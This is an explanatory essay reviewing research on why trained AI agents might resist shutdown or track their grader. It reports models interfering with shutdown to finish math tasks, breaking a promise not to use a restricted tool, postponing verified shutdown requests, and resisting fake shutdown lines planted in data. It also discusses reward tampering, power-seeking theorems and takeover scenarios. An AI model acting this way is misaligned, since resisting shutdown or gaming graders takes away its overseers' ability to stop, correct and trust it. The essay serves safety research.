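Training can also spread a trait that isn't part of the reward function. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple agent and GRPO, a common training method for language models. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, but some actions also had an extra trait. The trait became more common when it tended to go with high quality and less common when it tended to go with low quality. If no action had the trait, training couldn't change how common it was.

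Training that rewards success could also make an agent more persistent. Suppose an agent pushes past obstacles in 20 of 100 attempts, and succeeds in 60 percent of those attempts but only 40 percent of the others. If training simply copied the successful attempts, the share showing persistence would rise from 20 to 27 percent. A developer who never rewarded resistance to shutdown could still end up with some resistance if the agent treats a shutdown request as one more obstacle. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures, so developers can find out which parts of training make a misaligned trait more common.

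### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar accept that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward. They assume that it learns some goal, which they write as a reward function, and that its behavior in training was optimal for that goal. They call all such goals the training-compatible goal set. For CoinRun, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

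The agent then faces a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states that never came up in training. Training puts no limits on the rewards of these new states, so swapping the rewards of any two of them produces another goal compatible with training.

The proof uses a state that the agent can keep returning to. Write *V* for the expected number of visits, with each visit discounted by its delay, and suppose that *V* is greater than 1:

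1. Under some goal, shutdown is best. Being off has a reward of *a*, and the other state has a reward of *b* per visit, so *a* is at least *Vb*. That makes *a* greater than *b*, if *b* is positive.
2. Swap the two rewards. Returning to the other state is now worth *Va*, and shutdown is worth only *b*.
3. Since *Va* is greater than *b*, the agent avoids shutdown.

If there are *n* such states, at least *n* times as many goals favor avoiding shutdown as favor shutting down. With nine such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least 90 percent of the goals that favor one or the other. The discount factor γ determines which states count toward *n*. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and ten more for each return, *V* is greater than 1 only when γ is above about 0.93.

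The result also depends on the agent collecting the reward for being off only once, while it collects the other state's reward on every visit. Turner and colleagues' off state instead gives its reward at every step. The proof also requires that no reward is negative. Suppose *V* is 10, being off scores −3 and the other state scores −2 per visit. Shutdown is better, at −3 against −20. Swapping the two rewards still leaves shutdown better, at −2 against −30. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that has learned to assign a negative reward to every step.

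Krakovna and Kramar call these simplifying assumptions and hope other researchers will relax them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes the assumption that the agent is equally likely to learn any compatible goal. As in his example of the old woman crossing the street, adding bad options doesn't make a decent person much more likely to choose one. Someone who has never seen an albino snake before probably still won't steal one left unattended. Language models also learn general ideas such as theft, he argues, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

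This is a convincing objection to the 90 percent figure, but it doesn't settle which lesson a model will apply in a new situation. A model will probably accept a request to shut down if it has learned to respect people's requests, but it might not if it has learned to finish whatever it starts. Thorstad agrees that including shutdown requests in training could make models safer.

### Models that track the grader

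An agent could learn to pursue the grader's approval. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards doing the job properly, an agent that wants approval behaves like one that wants to do the job properly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader.

In one experiment, two copies of the same model were each trained on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its coding task.

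The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it saw any documents. So the larger change came when the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty and became far more honest. In tests of coding style, the late version also sided more with the grader against users and developers than the early version did. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and a fictional regulation, changed much less.

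Pursuing the grader's approval is different from cheating on a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that a model could skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader. A model that does consider the grader could also behave well. The two may still be related. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat followed the grader more strongly than the original did, with an average shift in behavior of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

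This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to track its grader, but not that it always does. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Differences in training might explain this, since more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely in the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*. OpenAI has also replaced o3 several times since.

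An agent that pursues the grader's approval would respond to shutdown according to the score it expects for a stopped run. If it expects a fail, it has the incentive calculated above to resist shutdown, but if it expects full marks for stopping on request, it has a reason to stop. The stopping value is now the score the agent expects, which the developer may not know.

### Stopping a model before it finishes

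*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) is the largest study of unfinished tasks, with more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of math problems, and partway through it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

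Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials, according to Thorstad's summary. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if that interrupted its task left its rate at 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction took priority over all others. Models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

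Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The user had asked the model to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from solving them, without making clear which mattered more. The researchers recreated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter standard, counting anything except immediately going ahead with the shutdown as a failure. They ran each condition 1,000 times:

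| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials, and did so again when the request came after the task.

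In the comments, one reader objected that this is still the classic argument about shutdown. In this reader's view, the model inferred that being shut down would prevent it from finishing its task, and the clearer instructions only gave it a stronger reason to comply. Another reader distinguished a narrow version of the argument, in which a model resists shutdown because of its current task, from a general one, in which training has taught it to preserve itself whatever the task. This second reader thought the narrow version and ordinary instruction-following explained everything in the test. The first reader replied that helping with the current task is what makes a goal instrumental, and expected models to apply the same reasoning more widely as they improve.

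The two explanations seem compatible. Unclear instructions leave open whether a stopped run counts as a failure. If it does, the model has an incentive to resist, as in the pass-or-fail example. Under the clearer instructions, stopping in effect earns full marks, which removes the incentive.

The results are harder to reconcile with a general drive to survive. A model with such a drive should also resist shutdown after it has submitted its answers, or when it learns that a newer model will replace it, but no model did. Gemini did not resist in any of 1,000 trials, so its true rate of resistance is probably below 0.3 percent. These results fit LeCun's reply about the coffee robot, that people can turn it off once the coffee has arrived.

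One reason for caution is that Gemini's output often suggested the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle. This happened in 33 percent of its failures without the advance warning and in 89 percent of the much smaller number with it. Another is that the instructions' effect depended on their wording. When Google DeepMind tried the clarified instructions that Schlatter's group at Palisade Research had written, they worked less well than its own. Developers have since released successors to all of these models.

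### Interrupting agents in the middle of their work

*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tests newer models on more realistic work. The researchers took recordings of agents doing programming tasks, inserted a shutdown request, and asked a model to continue from there. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (sessions between developers and coding agents). The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

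The 63,000 tests covered every combination of seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six wordings of the shutdown request and ten positions in each recording. The models postponed the shutdown, refused it or carried on working in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In a third test, they hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files and other data that the agent read during its task. The correct response to these requests was to keep working. Every column of the table except the last gives rates of non-compliance.

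| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
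| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Newer versions of GPT, Claude Fable, Gemini and Kimi have already replaced four of the seven.

Some apparent resistance to shutdown is caution about who sent the request. Fable 5's resistance fell from 23 percent to 0 when it could check the request's signature, and it ignored nearly every fake request. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone, so a stranger could turn it off with a line in a spreadsheet. A test that rewards stopping whenever the word "shutdown" appears would still rank Gemini as safer than Fable 5.

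Caution doesn't explain everything, however. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
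| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop but chooses to postpone | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

The second pair of reasons, that the task comes first or is nearly finished, accounts for between a quarter and a third of non-compliance in each dataset. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a request was genuine and still postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". An agent with a pass-or-fail reward has the most to lose at this point. In response to another message, which told Kimi to stop because Kimi had almost used up its token budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". However, a stated reason may not be the real cause of a response, and half of the non-compliant responses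 on SWE-bench included no reason.

In all three datasets, models complied most often when told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use their changes. On SWE-chat, the rate of non-compliance was 0.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for a plain request to stop. An agent that wants to finish its task loses nothing by stopping work that nobody will use, so this result supports the explanation that models resist stopping because the task is unfinished. But a request in the name of a human overseer, which didn't mention the value of the work, had a rate of 0.4 percent on SWE-chat. Without the signature check, it produced the least non-compliance of all six requests, so authority seems to matter as well as the task.

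*ShutdownMod* tests only what a model does after it receives a request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. The tests also cover only goals that people gave the models in the conversation, so they don't show how a model would protect a goal it had acquired in training.

### Does resistance rise near the end?

A shortest-path agent with a fixed penalty for being off has more reason to resist an imminent stop as it gets closer to finishing. *ShutdownMod* allows a rough check of this prediction, because the requests came at different points in each recording.

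On SWE-bench, the rate of non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 percent in the last, though not steadily. Statements that the task was nearly finished also became more common toward the end. This fits the prediction, but DeepSeek accounts for about 70 percent of the rise in non-compliance. It supplied a seventh of the responses, and its rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 percent.

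On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5 percent around the middle and fell to 1.9 percent at the end. Much of the fall came from Qwen, whose rate dropped from 21.6 percent in the first tenth to 2.9 percent in the last, mostly because it became less suspicious of the request. Suspicion is unrelated to how much work remains, so that part of the fall isn't evidence against the prediction. But responses in which the model put the task first or called it nearly finished also became less common between the middle and the end, although the prediction was that they would become more common. On SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 percent throughout.

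One possible explanation is that position in a recording is a poor measure of remaining work. An agent might finish a task well before its last message and spend the rest of the recording checking its work. If the agent believed it had already succeeded, it would have little to lose by stopping, and the rate should fall at the very end. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much of the task was complete at each point and whether the agent could still lose credit for it.

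The prediction also concerns how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. In these tests the agent gave up nothing by carrying on, so even a weak incentive might be enough to make it resist. A closer test would lower the agent's score for resisting and measure the most it would give up at each stage.

### Goals with a limit

Solving a fixed set of math problems is a bounded goal, and the models in Google DeepMind's test let people turn them off once they had met that goal. The test included no resources for them to acquire. As with LeCun's travel planner, a pass-or-fail score limits the value of extra resources to an agent but doesn't remove the incentive to acquire them. A length penalty doesn't remove it either, because it penalizes the agent's steps but not any computers it takes over.

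A stricter test would tell an agent to keep a quantity within a range, such as 40 to 60 boxes in a warehouse, so that it has to stop adding boxes while it can still add more. An agent that keeps going past 60 may have formed a habit in training tasks where more was always better, may believe that a grader rewards a larger number, or may have lost track of the instruction during a long run. Repeating the range at every step would test the last explanation, and changing the model's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, would help separate the other two. None of these explanations would show a flaw in the mathematical form of bounded objectives, because the instruction itself gives no reason to exceed 60.

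Episode length also limits an agent that pursues reward. Redwood Research argues that such an agent is unlikely to take over the world if a grader scores it after it builds a single piece of software for training other models, because it wouldn't have enough time before the reward arrived. If the agent regards its entire deployment as one episode, seizing power becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score. The incentive depends on how long the agent thinks the episode is, which could differ from the length its developer chose.

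An agent could also care about only part of an episode. With one reward at the end, every action has the same return, so an agent that cares about the whole episode and one that cares only about the return on its current action behave identically in training. Redwood Research suggests that the second kind might be safer, since a single action is almost never enough to take over. A developer could try to produce this kind of agent with MONA, by giving each action a separate approval score during training, and then drop that score when deploying the agent.

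The essay also describes agents that want to keep influencing what the deployed system does beyond any single episode, and that will give up reward to avoid being replaced. Developers could produce such an agent by accident. An agent that wants only a high score now will probably reveal this, for example by setting its own reward to the maximum when someone honestly offers it control of its training. If developers keep training against such behavior, they may end up with an agent that passes up the reward to stay in use.
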